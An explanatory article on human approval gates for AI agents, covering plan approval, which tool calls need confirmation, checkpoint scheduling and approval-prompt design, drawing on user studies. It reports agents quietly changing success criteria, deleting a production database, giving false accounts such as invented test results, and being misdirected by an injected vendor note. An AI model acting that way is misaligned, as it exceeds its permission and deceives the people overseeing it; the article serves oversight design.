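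Agents can also revise the plan as they go. In the Reddit threads, developers complained that agents changed the criteria for success, added work nobody had asked for, or built on their own earlier assumptions during long sessions. A changed criterion is especially hard to notice afterwards. Suppose the approved plan required the agent to stop if more than 4,200 customers matched. The agent finds 6,000, raises the limit and deletes them all. It can then truthfully report that the deletion stayed within the limit, and a manager who doesn't remember the original number will see nothing wrong.

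Ten of the 12 people in Mozannar and colleagues' study changed the plan while the agent was running, with mixed success. Three wanted the changes to be easier to see, and three found it excessive to have to approve a change they had requested. Requiring a new approval for every edit would annoy users without giving them new information.

### What to approve and when to ask again

None of these studies tested a rule for renewed approval, but the failures they describe suggest one. It starts with a plan specific enough that somebody can tell when the agent has left it. Developers in Park and colleagues' study wrote down what the agent must not do, which files it could change and how to tell that the work was finished. One called this a "change contract". The manager's plan could cover similar ground, with a few additions for data and email:

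| What the plan must state | The manager's plan |
|---|---|
| How the agent understands the request | "Old" means no order since the end of 2021 |
| What it will change, with a limit | Delete at most 4,200 rows from the customer table |
| What it must leave alone | Invoices, and every customer with an unpaid invoice |
| What it will send, and to whom | One email with totals but no names, to the sales team |
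| What it can't undo, and what the fallback is | A fresh backup can restore the rows; nothing can recall the email |
| What it has assumed but not checked | No other program needs the deleted records |
| When it has finished, and when it must stop | Finished when no matching customers remain and the email has gone; stop if the backup fails or more than 4,200 customers match |

The manager should read the assumptions with particular care, because someone who knows the company can add most there. If the agent can't fill in a row, the manager can approve only more investigation, such as another read-only query that could show whether any program has used these records recently.

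After approval, the harness should keep its own copy of the plan where the model can't change it. It should also enforce the parts of the plan that ordinary code can check. A limit of 4,200 rows is dependable only if the harness counts the rows before allowing the deletion. The harness can check tables and recipients in the same way, but it can't easily check whether the agent is using the intended meaning of "old". If a mistake there would be serious, the manager should also review the delete command just before it runs.

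The agent should stop and ask again if a change would make any row of the approved plan untrue, or would have an effect that the plan doesn't mention. In the manager's case, the following changes need a new approval:

- The agent wants to count customers as old after three years without an order.
- More than 4,200 customers match, or the agent needs to change a second table.
- The email would go to another recipient, or would include customers' names.
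- The backup fails, so the deletion can no longer be undone.
- The agent discovers that the accounting software reads the old records.
- The agent wants to change the conditions for finishing or stopping.

The agent doesn't need to ask before retrying a query that timed out, deleting in smaller batches or running two independent checks in a different order. It can also proceed if the count is slightly lower than expected. But if only 12 customers match instead of roughly 4,200, the agent should stop, even though 12 is well within the limit, because the query or the original count is probably wrong.

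A request for renewed approval should show the old and new wording side by side, the reason for the change and what the agent has already done. The agent may have already removed 2,000 customer records from the database when the manager reviews the new plan. Rejecting the plan would then leave the job half finished, so the manager also needs to know whether the agent can restore those records.

If the manager personally asks for a change, such as keeping all customers in Norway, that instruction can count as approval, provided the harness finds no other difference between the two versions. If the agent has also added a recipient to the email, the manager needs to approve that addition.

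## Choosing which actions need approval

An approved plan specifies when the manager's agent should return with a new plan, but not which tool calls should wait for a person's approval along the way. The harness could request approval for all of them, for certain types of action, for those that look risky, or at a few chosen points in a long task. This choice largely determines *g*, the share of dangerous actions the gate stops, and it also determines how many harmless actions the reviewer has to read.

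### Asking about everything

If a harness requires approval for every tool call, nobody has to predict what might go wrong. Even if the agent finds an unusual way to delete records, the manager still gets an approval request. This can be a sensible rule for a short task on a live system, or for the first day with an unfamiliar agent.

But it scales badly. If the clean-up takes 60 tool calls and the manager needs 20 seconds to read each one properly, the prompts take 20 minutes, and the manager can't do much else in between. Most of the prompts would be for queries that change nothing. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised agents on tasks such as travel planning and image editing. One said that if checking every step were necessary, "I'd rather do it myself".

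### Asking by type of action

Most products sort actions in advance. Of the 21 products that Wang and colleagues examined, 16 let users set boundaries, such as which folders or network addresses the agent can reach, and 14 let them write policies. A rule that allows reading anything in the project folder is easy to enforce because ordinary code compares the file's path with the rule and always gets the same answer, even if the agent has picked up hidden instructions from a web page.

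Coding agents bundle such rules into *permission modes*, which apply to a whole session. In Claude Code's most cautious mode for ordinary work, the model can read files but must ask before editing them or running most commands. Another mode allows file edits without asking but still asks about most other commands. Plan mode, the automatic check and the bypass option are also permission modes. A mode for unattended runs denies anything the user hasn't allowed beforehand. Users can add exceptions through allow rules, which should ideally be narrow, such as one that permits only the exact command that runs a project's tests.

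OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes two sandboxes for Codex. The usual one lets the agent write to its workspace, and the other is read-only. The "on-request" approval setting prompts the user at the sandbox boundary, a granular setting shows only some categories of prompt, and "never" shows none. If the sandbox stays on, "never" means that the agent can't get permission to leave it. Full Access mode carries more risk because it removes the boundary as well as the prompts. The paper describes Full Access as a way to remove friction at the expense of oversight.

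Sorting actions by type can fail because two actions of the same type can have very different effects. Wang and colleagues give the example of deleting every temporary file in a project. Whether that is safe depends on how the project uses those files, which a rule about delete commands can't account for.

For computer-use agents, the action type is almost useless for deciding what needs approval, since nearly everything they do is a click, a scroll or a keystroke. A rule would have to identify the button being clicked, which is difficult because buttons can move. Chen and colleagues point out that after even a short delay, the agent may do something other than what a person checked. For example, a user might approve a click on "Archive" that lands on "Delete" because the page has reloaded. Shell commands are easier to log and inspect, but a single command can usually do more than a click.

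Whether an action needs approval also depends on where it happens. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, one in live use. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to a configuration that let the agent write to production systems during a development task. The same deletion on a test copy might have taken a few minutes to repair.

The set of actions that can run without approval also tends to grow. Each click on "always allow" removes some future prompts, and Wang and colleagues found no principled mechanism that narrows the permissions again. One remedy would be to have each allow rule expire when the task the user created it for ends.

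Designers can have a model write the rules, but it will leave gaps. Wang and colleagues cite a system called AgentSpec, whose generated rules covered only 71% of the necessary constraints. These gaps matter less if the harness asks for approval whenever no rule covers an action, because the user then only has to answer an extra prompt. If the harness runs such actions by default, a missing rule can lead to the loss of a database.

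### Reversibility, reach and cost

Whoever writes the rules needs a way to decide which actions are worth a prompt. A rough calculation helps:

benefit of asking = *w* × *d* × *L*

Here *w* is the chance that the action is wrong, *d* is the chance that the reviewer then refuses it, and *L* is the loss that would remain after any repair. Asking makes sense if the benefit exceeds the cost of the interruption. (This kind of reasoning is older than today's agents. Zhou and colleagues point to Eric Horvitz's work on using expected utility to decide when software should step in.)

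Suppose an action has a 2% chance of being wrong (*w*), the manager has a 50% chance of catching the mistake (*d*), and each interruption costs £2 of the manager's time. Asking before a deletion that could cost the company £20,000 is worth £200, far more than the interruption costs, while asking before a query that would waste 50p of computing if it were wrong is worth only half a penny.

Designers rarely know *w*, because it depends on the agent, the task and the data. But they can often estimate *L* from the action itself, and the usual criteria of reversibility, reach and cost are rough guides to it. If an action is irreversible, no repair will reduce the loss. An action that reaches outside the user's workspace can affect people who never agreed to the risk and systems the user can't restore. An expensive action can hurt the user even if they eventually get the money back.

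OpenAI applies similar criteria in Codex's automatic reviewer. Its list of actions to block includes destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage and sending private data to untrusted destinations. It also includes broad or persistent weakening of security, which the three criteria can miss. Turning off a password requirement costs nothing, happens on the user's own machine and takes seconds to reverse, but while the requirement is off, other mistakes or attacks can do more damage.

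Each criterion also has cases that are hard to classify. Many mail programs let the user "unsend" a message, but they usually do this by holding it back for a few seconds, so the button helps only if somebody spots the mistake in that time. If the manager's agent sends customers' names to the wrong address at three in the morning, nobody will spot the mistake in time. A designer should count an action as reversible only if somebody is likely to notice a mistake while it can still be undone. By that standard, moving a file to a recycle bin that empties after 30 days is reversible for a document the team opens daily, but perhaps not for an old tax record.

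An action's reach is hard to judge because a workspace can have connections that the agent's permissions don't reflect. The agent might edit a price list in the manager's own folder, which synchronises with a shared drive where 300 resellers see the new prices a minute later. In a software project, an agent can edit a build script without leaving the project folder, and the script may later run on the company's servers. Even reading can send information outside the workspace. If an agent searches the web for a customer's name together with "unpaid debts", the search company receives both.

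Cost limits often fail because they apply to one action at a time. An agent that must ask before spending more than £50 can still buy 40 items at £30 each, spending £1,200 in total. It can also rent a server for £2 an hour and leave it running for 30 days, which costs £1,440. The harness should therefore add up spending over the whole task and count a subscription or rental at what it will cost until somebody cancels it. Even then, the limit will miss actions that are free to take but can lead to large costs later, such as sending an email that accepts a supplier's terms.

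### Agents that buy, write and delete on the user's behalf

OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025, set an early pattern for how computer-use agents apply these criteria. It asked for confirmation before actions such as purchases, messages and deletions. On some sensitive sites, such as email services, it worked only under supervision and paused if the user left the page. It handed control back to the user to enter passwords and payment details, and it declined some tasks, including banking transactions.

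These measures deal with different problems. A confirmation works well if there is one clear moment when the action takes effect, such as the click that places an order. An inbox has many such moments and contains text from strangers, some of whom may be trying to misdirect the agent, so supervising the whole visit makes more sense. Handing control to the user keeps a password away from the model. Refusing a task protects users from approving it too hastily, but makes the agent less useful.

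OpenAI trained Operator's model to request confirmation before significant actions, so it did so only if it identified the next click as significant. If a button labelled "Continue" placed an order, the model might click it without requesting confirmation. A gate in the harness has the same weakness if it receives only clicks, but it can reliably stop a call to a tool whose sole purpose is to place orders.

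Other companies set similar rules in 2025. Anthropic's browser extension asked users before publishing content, making purchases or sharing personal data, and it blocked some categories of site, including financial services. Google designed its Chrome agent to pause before making purchases or payments or sending messages, and to ask before opening certain banking or medical sites.

Not all agents asked for such confirmations, however. Zhou and colleagues tried nine agents and found that most ran a task from start to finish. Some paused, but only when they couldn't continue, for example because they lacked login or payment details. An agent that stops to request a card number does so at a sensible moment, but it doesn't ask the user whether the basket contains the right items.

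OpenAI's newer always-on agents, called Dots, combine several approaches. Each has its own cloud computer and browser and can keep working after the user closes the chat. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a Dot uses only read-only tools for background research it starts on its own. Users can write Custom Rules that require approval for particular actions or block them. Users always do some sensitive tasks themselves, such as changing a password. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a Dot acts.

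In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a Dot notices that its user is working through dinner and suggests two deliveries with prices. The user picks one. The Dot then shows the order details and waits for approval before placing the order. The second check is useful because the order also includes a delivery address and perhaps an extra fee, which the user did not approve by choosing a meal.

Keverenge reports that a Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Few users will write a rule for every action in every app they connect, so for most actions the protection will probably come from OpenAI's defaults and its separate check. OpenAI says that for screen control in Codex, the user still has to approve individual apps even if the automatic reviewer handles other requests. This is a manageable number of decisions, but each is broad, since approving a mail app doesn't in itself distinguish between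 reading a message and sending one.

An always-on agent also has to handle users who don't answer. The safe default is to wait, but a request that made sense last night may be wrong by morning. A dinner order is no longer useful, and a flight may cost twice as much. Pending requests should therefore expire, and the harness should check the price again before acting on a late approval.

### Asking by estimated risk

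The harness can estimate the risk of each action in context, rather than rely on a fixed list, and ask for approval only when the risk exceeds a threshold. The agent could then delete a temporary file it had just created, but would have to ask before deleting a customer table. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues found no product that screened actions by risk, but Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer a second model that evaluates tool calls. This model mostly decides in the person's place rather than selecting which calls the person should review.

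Requiring approval only for actions whose estimated risk passes a threshold can greatly reduce the number of prompts. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and the risk estimate flags 90% of the dangerous actions and 5% of the harmless ones. The reviewer then gets about 509 prompts instead of 10,000, and 9 of them are for dangerous actions. But about 98% of the prompts are still false alarms, and one dangerous action runs without review. Lowering the threshold might catch it but would also produce many more prompts.

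A risk estimate can also be wrong because the model lacks information. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that tries to read `/etc/passwd`, a system file that lists a computer's user accounts, while fixing a bug in a web application. Whether the file is relevant to the bug depends on how the user's server works and how much risk the user accepts, and the user may not include either in the request. A fixed rule that limits the agent to the project folder makes this judgment unnecessary. Risk estimates are therefore safer when they supplement fixed rules and can trigger extra prompts but can't cancel the prompt before a deletion.

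Users' own sense of risk is also an incomplete guide to which actions need approval. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study wanted more checks on important tasks such as planning a trip and fewer on trivial ones such as filling a shopping cart. But agents often failed at the shopping task, which annoyed participants. They may have been right that a wrong grocery item does little harm (*L* in the formula above), but they underestimated how often it would happen (*w*).

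### Placing checks in a long task

All of these rules apply to one action at a time. In a long task, a small early mistake can ruin all the later work that depends on it, even if no single step is risky enough to need approval. Zhou and colleagues therefore ask how often a user should check the work to minimize the task's total time.

Researchers based one model on a routine they observed in people who supervise agents. The user checks whether the latest result is right. If it is wrong, the user goes back to the last point known to be correct and inspects each later step until they find the first mistake. The user corrects that step, and the agent redoes it and everything after it. Frequent checks take more time but leave fewer steps to search and redo after a mistake.

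Suppose the user has confirmed the work up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. If every step takes the same time to check and redo, the expected time from there to the end of the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P*(*i*, *j*) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*i*, *m*) × [(*m* − *i*) × *D* + *K* + (*j* − *m* + 1) × *R* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. The symbols mean the following:

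- *C* is the time for one check, *D* the time to inspect one step while looking for a mistake, *K* the time to explain the correction, and *R* the time to redo one step.
- *P*(*i*, *j*) is the chance that all steps after *i*, up to and including *j*, are right. It is the product of their success probabilities.
- *F*(*i*, *m*) is the chance that the first mistake is in step *m*. To get it, multiply the success probabilities of the steps between *i* and *m* by the chance that *m* fails.
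- *V*(*j*) is the shortest expected time from step *j* to the end, using the best choice of later checks. After the last step, it is zero.

The user always spends time on the check. If everything is right, only the time from step *j* onwards remains. If step *m* is the first mistake, the user inspects *m* − *i* steps and explains the correction, and the agent redoes steps *m* to *j*. The process then continues from step *m* − 1, the last one known to be right. The agent's first run of each step is left out because it takes the same time under any schedule.

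Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with five steps whose success probabilities are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Checking, inspecting and redoing each take one unit of time. They leave out *K* when choosing the checks, because the user has to explain each correction no matter when the check happens.

The calculation starts at the end, where step 4 is known to be right and the only option is to run step 5 and check it. Step 5 has a 15% chance of being wrong. An error adds one unit for inspection and one for redoing the step, and puts the user back in the same position. So *V*(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + *V*(4)), which gives *V*(4) = 1.3 / 0.85, or about 1.53.

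If the user knows step 3 is right, they can check after step 4 or wait until step 5. Checking after step 4 gives an expected time of 2.96, and waiting gives 2.39, so waiting is better. Working backwards in this way fills the whole table. The best choice in each row is in bold.

| Last step known to be right | Next check after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | After step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
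| None yet | 7.69 | **7.51** | 7.85 | 8.42 | 8.89 |
| Step 1 | | 5.50 | **5.48** | 5.77 | 5.94 |
| Step 2 | | | 3.67 | 3.52 | **3.22** |
| Step 3 | | | | 2.96 | **2.39** |
| Step 4 | | | | | **1.53** |

The best schedule is to check after step 2 and again after step 5. The first two steps are unreliable, so it helps to check them before the agent builds on them, while the last three are reliable enough to check together. If the first check shows that step 2 was wrong, the next check should come after step 3, though checking again after step 2 would be almost as good.

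This schedule takes 7.5 units on average, compared with 9.0 for checking after every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. If the first run of each step also takes one unit, the schedule saves about 15% of the whole task's total compared with checking only at the end.

How often a user should check an agent's work depends partly on how reliable the agent is. In a simulated 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues found that the user should check after nearly every step if the agent's success rate per step is 70% or less. Above 80%, the best number of checks falls quickly, and at 99% a single check at the end is best. Checks should also be further apart when they take longer or when repairs are quicker. If a few steps in the middle are especially unreliable, the checks should cluster around them.

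The model simplifies by treating a corrected step as equally likely to fail again. If the user's explanation makes another failure less likely, the model overestimates repair time.

### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people from a university community. Participants supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. The researchers planted a mistake at the same position both times so only the timing of the checks differed.

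Average completion time fell 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Users spent more time on checks in total, but each check was 38% shorter because they only had to consider the most recent steps. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred to check only at the end.

Intermediate checks cut task time by about 29% when a mistake occurred early in the task and by about 2% when it occurred in the middle. When it occurred late, they made the task 4.5% slower, because the earlier checks had found nothing.

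The average saving might be different in ordinary use, because every trial in the comparison contained a mistake. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of real runs would contain none, and intermediate checks would only slow those down. Other runs would contain several mistakes, and the checks could save more time there. In tests with people, the researchers compared the schedule only with a check at the end, not with a check at every step. They compared other frequencies only in simulations.

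Most participants (83%) agreed that intermediate checks helped to prevent harmful errors. This figure reflects their opinion of a simulation in which the worst outcome was a wrong product or a spoiled dish, and it does not measure harm.

### Asking before a step that can't be redone

In this model, the user sees each step only after it has run. That suits an image edit, which the agent can repeat, but not an email. Suppose step 4 in the five-step example emails the customer summary. The best schedule has checks after steps 2 and 5, so the manager would first see the email after it had been sent. The model would count an email to the wrong recipient as one unit to inspect and one unit to redo.

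This problem gets worse as agents improve. With a success rate of 99% per step, the best schedule under the model is one check at the end, whether the task is to crop photographs or to delete customer records. A 1% chance of deleting the wrong records could still justify asking for approval first, because the loss would be so large. Zhou and colleagues recognise this limitation and suggest that future versions count money and risk as well as time, and explore mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

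A mandatory check needn't add much time. If the manager must always check before step 4 runs, the same calculation gives a new best schedule, with checks after steps 1, 3 and 5. The expected time rises from 7.5 to 7.8 units, plus the time to read the email. The check before step 4 also does some of the work of the earlier schedule's check after step 2.

The designer can sometimes make an irreversible step reversible. For example, the agent can leave the email as a draft, and it can mark the 4,200 customers as deleted while keeping their records for a month. The model's schedule then works for every step until somebody sends the draft or erases the records, and the designer puts a separate gate before either action.

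If the manager's agent deletes the records outright, the most useful place to pause for approval is just before the deletion, when the manager can also review how the agent chose the customers. The email needs a separate approval because its totals and recipients may not be final until the deletion has finished.

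## What the reviewer needs to see

Suppose the harness pauses the manager's agent just before it deletes the records, and the permission prompt shows the command `python3 cleanup.py --apply`. The manager can allow or deny the command but can't see how many customer records it will delete. The gate is in the right place and the prompt is accurate, but the manager has almost nothing to base a decision on.

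### When the command hides its effect

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and compile a program again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a routine command for the job. Because `make` takes its instructions from a file in the project, the command deletes only a folder of build files in one project but deletes the source code and the project's whole history in another. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell these cases apart, however carefully they read it.

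The 290 public reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* include many such surprises. They date from February 2024 to March 2026, and most come from GitHub. Confirmed harm appears in 158 of them, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 point out a weakness without showing harm. Because people choose what to report, the 31 cases with uninformative prompts can't show how often prompts mislead users in general. In the cases of harm or attack where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered, 40% involved some permanent loss.

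A bad approval prompt can also make a harmless action hard to understand. In one example from the same paper, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. The approval prompt showed a dense shell script with an error check, an edit and a search, although its only effect was to change one word. It also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, which can rewrite other files too, and a user tired of deciphering scripts might well accept.

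Products differ in how much they show the reviewer. Wang and colleagues found that some approval prompts, including the default in the agent Manus, gave almost no context, while Claude Code's default showed the raw command. A few products explained the risk or let the user expand a summary for more detail. The most informative displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after an edit, mostly appeared with file changes and plans. Prompts for single commands, which are far more common, usually showed the least.

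The harness can sometimes find out what a command does by trying it first. Wu and colleagues' system runs each command in a sandbox without network access, records the effects, and undoes them if the reviewer rejects the command. In one case, a script meant to check a project's dependencies read a file of credentials and then tried to connect to outside addresses. The system reduced the 165-kilobyte record of the run to a 3.4-kilobyte report that included both actions. Wu and colleagues used a language model as the reviewer, so their experiments don't show how well people would use such a report. A trial run can also miss effects, because a script may behave differently when it has network access or set up something that takes effect only later.

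### The invoice experiment

In the invoice case, the reviewer would need more than a perfect description of one command. A vendor's note misled the agent into putting raw rows into report.csv for an auditor who was supposed to get only summary totals. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure, in which a permitted action completes something the user has forbidden.

To test what a reviewer needs to see in such cases, they recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. After two practice rounds, each person approved or denied 12 requests, half of them harmful, for 960 decisions in all. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some had as many as 12 steps. In some harmful requests, the problem was visible in the action itself, such as a forbidden recipient. In others, as with the invoices,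 the reviewer had to connect the action with earlier steps to see it.

The main measure was the *unsafe approval rate*, the share of harmful proposals that the reviewer approves. It equals 1 − *d* in the formula for averted harm. The researchers also measured how many harmless requests people approved.

| Interface | What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
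|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | Also the exact details of the tool call | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | Also the user's original instruction and every event in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
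| Linked evidence | The same facts as the full log, with the combined effect stated and linked to the events behind it | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The unsafe approval rate was 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the bare prompt. The full log added the user's instruction and the history at the same time, so the experiment can't show which helped more.

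The benefit of linked evidence over the full log is less certain. The raw rate of harmful approvals was 8.3 points lower with linked evidence, or 7.9 points lower after adjusting for differences between tasks and people. But the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from −19.7 to 3.8 points, which is consistent with a large reduction, no change, or a small increase. The interval is wide mainly because the comparison rests on 39 harmful approvals with the full log and 29 with linked evidence, from only 20 people per interface. If one group happened to have a few more people who were careful, that could account for much of the gap. Even if every decision were independent, a standard calculation would give an interval from about −20 to 3 points.

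There is better evidence that linking saves time compared with reading the full log. The estimated saving was 5.4 seconds per decision, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds. But the median decision with linking still took twice as long as with the bare prompt, and the extra time adds up over a working day.

The drop in approvals of harmless requests matters more in ordinary use, where harmful requests are rare. Suppose a reviewer gets 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the rates from the experiment still apply. With linked evidence, the reviewer would approve two or three harmful requests instead of five or six, but would wrongly refuse about 140 harmless ones instead of about 83. That could be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for edits to a draft.

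Hossain and colleagues didn't register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. Half the requests their volunteers saw were harmful, which may have made them more suspicious than people at work would be. The unsafe approval rate at work could therefore be higher with all four interfaces.

### Four rules for a prompt

The researchers designed the linked-evidence interface around four rules:

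- Quote the user's restriction. The reviewer sees "summary totals only" in the user's own words and doesn't have to remember it. This matters because an action can look sensible without being something the user asked for.
- Show the exact action, and check again if it changes. The prompt names the actual tool, file and recipient, and the approval covers only these. European rules for online payments are similar. As Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) explain in *Approve What, Exactly?*, an approval covers one amount and one payee, and a change to either makes it invalid.
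- State the combined effect. Directly above the buttons, the interface states that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that sending it would give it to the auditor. It doesn't call this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction.
- Link each claim to evidence. The interface highlights the events in which the agent selected the raw rows and wrote the file, and the reviewer can open them. If the harness doesn't know where part of a file came from, the prompt should show that gap.

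The first rule still applies when the action is described clearly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people without a software background decided whether to approve each action of a simulated assistant. The prompts used plain language and named the data, recipient or amount involved. The participants still approved 96 of 238 actions (40.3%) that went beyond the assigned task. Some probably welcomed the extra help, since 30 of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. But 12 also let it read private messages, and 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

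The user's restriction is also important for the software that prepares the evidence. When Hossain and colleagues removed the comparison with that restriction, their monitor recognised 30 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69, and false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases. A general warning such as "this action sends data outside the company" would be a poor substitute for that comparison.

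The interface did no better than the full log when a violation depended on a link across several steps. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may compress too much in these cases and that a small diagram of where the file came from could work better, though they haven't tested this.

### Why the evidence should come from the harness

Letting the agent write the approval prompt is the easiest way to make it readable, but the agent's description can mislead the reviewer. In the invoice case, the vendor's note that misled the agent could also have included an instruction to describe the attachment as "summary totals". Even without an attack, an agent that has misunderstood the task will probably repeat the misunderstanding when it describes its action.

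In the file reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing were wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in another 11%. One agent erased a file and then reported no problems.

People often believe an agent's account of what it has done. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched employees of a technology company use the browser agent Magentic-UI. One participant, who was ordering food, read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the shopping cart and accepted this, although the cart in the browser contained only two.

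An honest account can also leave out the important step. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final reports with the harness's record in a collection of 5,851 coding sessions. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Reports usually followed what the agent had done, but the further the work departed from the original plan, the more the reports resembled that plan. These reports described finished work rather than requesting approval, and a useful summary has to omit most actions. But a reviewer who relies on the agent's summary lets the agent decide which actions are worth mentioning.

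The harness carries out the tool calls, so it can record them as they happen without relying on the agent's memory or honesty. Hossain and colleagues' recorder also tracks where each file came from. If the agent reads the raw invoice rows and then writes report.csv, the harness marks the new file as derived from those rows, whatever the agent calls it. The marking is deliberately cautious, since the agent might have used the rows only to calculate a total, and the reviewer can open the file to check.

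The source of an approval prompt's text can greatly affect how many attacks a reviewer catches, at least when the reviewer is a language model. Kodathala and colleagues, who tested 15 models as reviewers but no people, found that the models caught 30% of attacks when the agent described its own action and 98% when trusted software generated the description from the actual tool call.

Evidence from the harness can still be wrong or incomplete. In a test with 120 violations, Hossain and colleagues' monitor flagged 107, reported missing evidence for six and missed seven. When the researchers removed part of the record, it detected 51 of 80 cumulative violations, down from 69 with the full record. A harness that records file operations but not what a script does internally could therefore produce a prompt that gives no sign that an important source is missing.

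The agent's explanation is still useful, because only the agent can give a reason for choosing an action. The prompt should show it separately from the recorded facts and label it as the agent's own account.

### What practitioners read and ask for

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they skim them. Some look mainly at one part, such as the named file (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). These habits are self-reported, and the volunteers may care more about permissions than most users do. Even so, a designer can't assume that someone will find a warning at the bottom of a long prompt.

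People also check some actions more closely than others. About three-quarters said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Two-thirds were less likely to allow an action that didn't fit the task. A prompt that puts the type of action and the user's original request at the top would help people check whether the two match, which they already try to do.

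In the survey, 62.6% of practitioners said they doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee described approving an action, only for the agent to do something different from what they expected. Another stepped in whenever an agent claimed to have made a change but didn't show it.

When the researchers asked what people wanted, 57.9% chose a lasting record of the agent's activity and 45.8% wanted to see what it had accessed. Yet 42.1% said they sometimes skip the agent's displayed reasoning because they are tired, short of time or have too much to read. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should make the important parts easier to find instead of just showing more. They also suggest that prompts state whether the user can undo an action and how. The four rules don't cover this, but with that information the manager would know whether a mistaken approval could be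 repaired in an hour or would mean losing the records for good.

### Faster checking and false confidence

A well-organised display can make people more confident in a wrong answer. In another experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people research questions with answers that Magentic-UI had already produced. Half the answers were wrong. Each person used the ordinary interface for some answers and a new one for others. The new interface listed the question's requirements, marked whether the agent had met them, and showed the agent's assumptions. Each item linked to the relevant text or screenshot.

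People took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject an answer with the new interface, compared with 271 with the old one. But overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, a difference of two answers out of 48. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.82 on a seven-point scale with the new interface, compared with 3.64 with the old one. The experiment was small and tested reviews of finished work, and reviewers may behave differently before an irreversible action. Still, a gate designer who measured only speed and confidence would have judged the new interface a clear success.

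One likely cause is that the requirement marks were based on the agent's own reasoning, so the reviewer saw a green tick even when the agent had wrongly concluded that it met a requirement. Participants also accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable. In an earlier test of three ways to summarise the work, people recognised only 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, but 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks weren't evenly balanced between the displays, so the size of this gap is uncertain. The finding still suggests that a prompt should show evidence about the result, since a sensible-looking process can produce a wrong one.

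Hossain and colleagues found no similar increase in false confidence. People's confidence matched their accuracy somewhat better with linked evidence than with the full log. However, the statements in that experiment were always correct. The researchers say a future study should include wrong or incomplete ones and measure whether reviewers notice.

Reviewers can act on a failure much more easily when they can see it. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* often missed silent defects but readily recognised faulty work when they saw a check fail. If the harness can test a claim, the approval prompt should therefore show the result, especially if the test failed.

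### One prompt, rewritten

The manager's agent is ready to delete customer records. A typical prompt might be:

> The agent wants to run `python3 cleanup.py --apply` to remove inactive customers as planned. Allow, always allow or deny?

The manager would probably allow this, since it matches the plan they approved. Here is a better prompt for the same action, with invented details:

| Part of the prompt | What the manager sees |
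|---|---|
| What you approved | "Delete at most 4,200 customers with no order since the end of 2021. Leave every customer with an unpaid invoice." |
| What will happen | This will delete 4,200 customers, **including 310 with unpaid invoices**. |
| What will run | `python3 cleanup.py --apply`, on the live customer database. If the script changes, you will need to approve it again. |
| Evidence | Test run on a copy of the database at 14:05. Open the list of 310 customers or the part of the script that selects them. |
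| Can you undo it? | A backup from 13:50 contains all 4,200 customers. Nobody has tested restoring it. |
| Not checked | Whether any other program uses these records. |
| The agent's explanation | "Removes inactive customers as planned." |
| Your choices | Allow once, deny, or deny and tell the agent what to change. |

The manager can now see the conflict by comparing the first two rows, and can tell the agent to leave out the 310 customers. The agent's explanation hasn't changed, but the manager no longer has to rely on it to decide. The "Always allow" option is gone, because approving this deletion shouldn't approve the next one.

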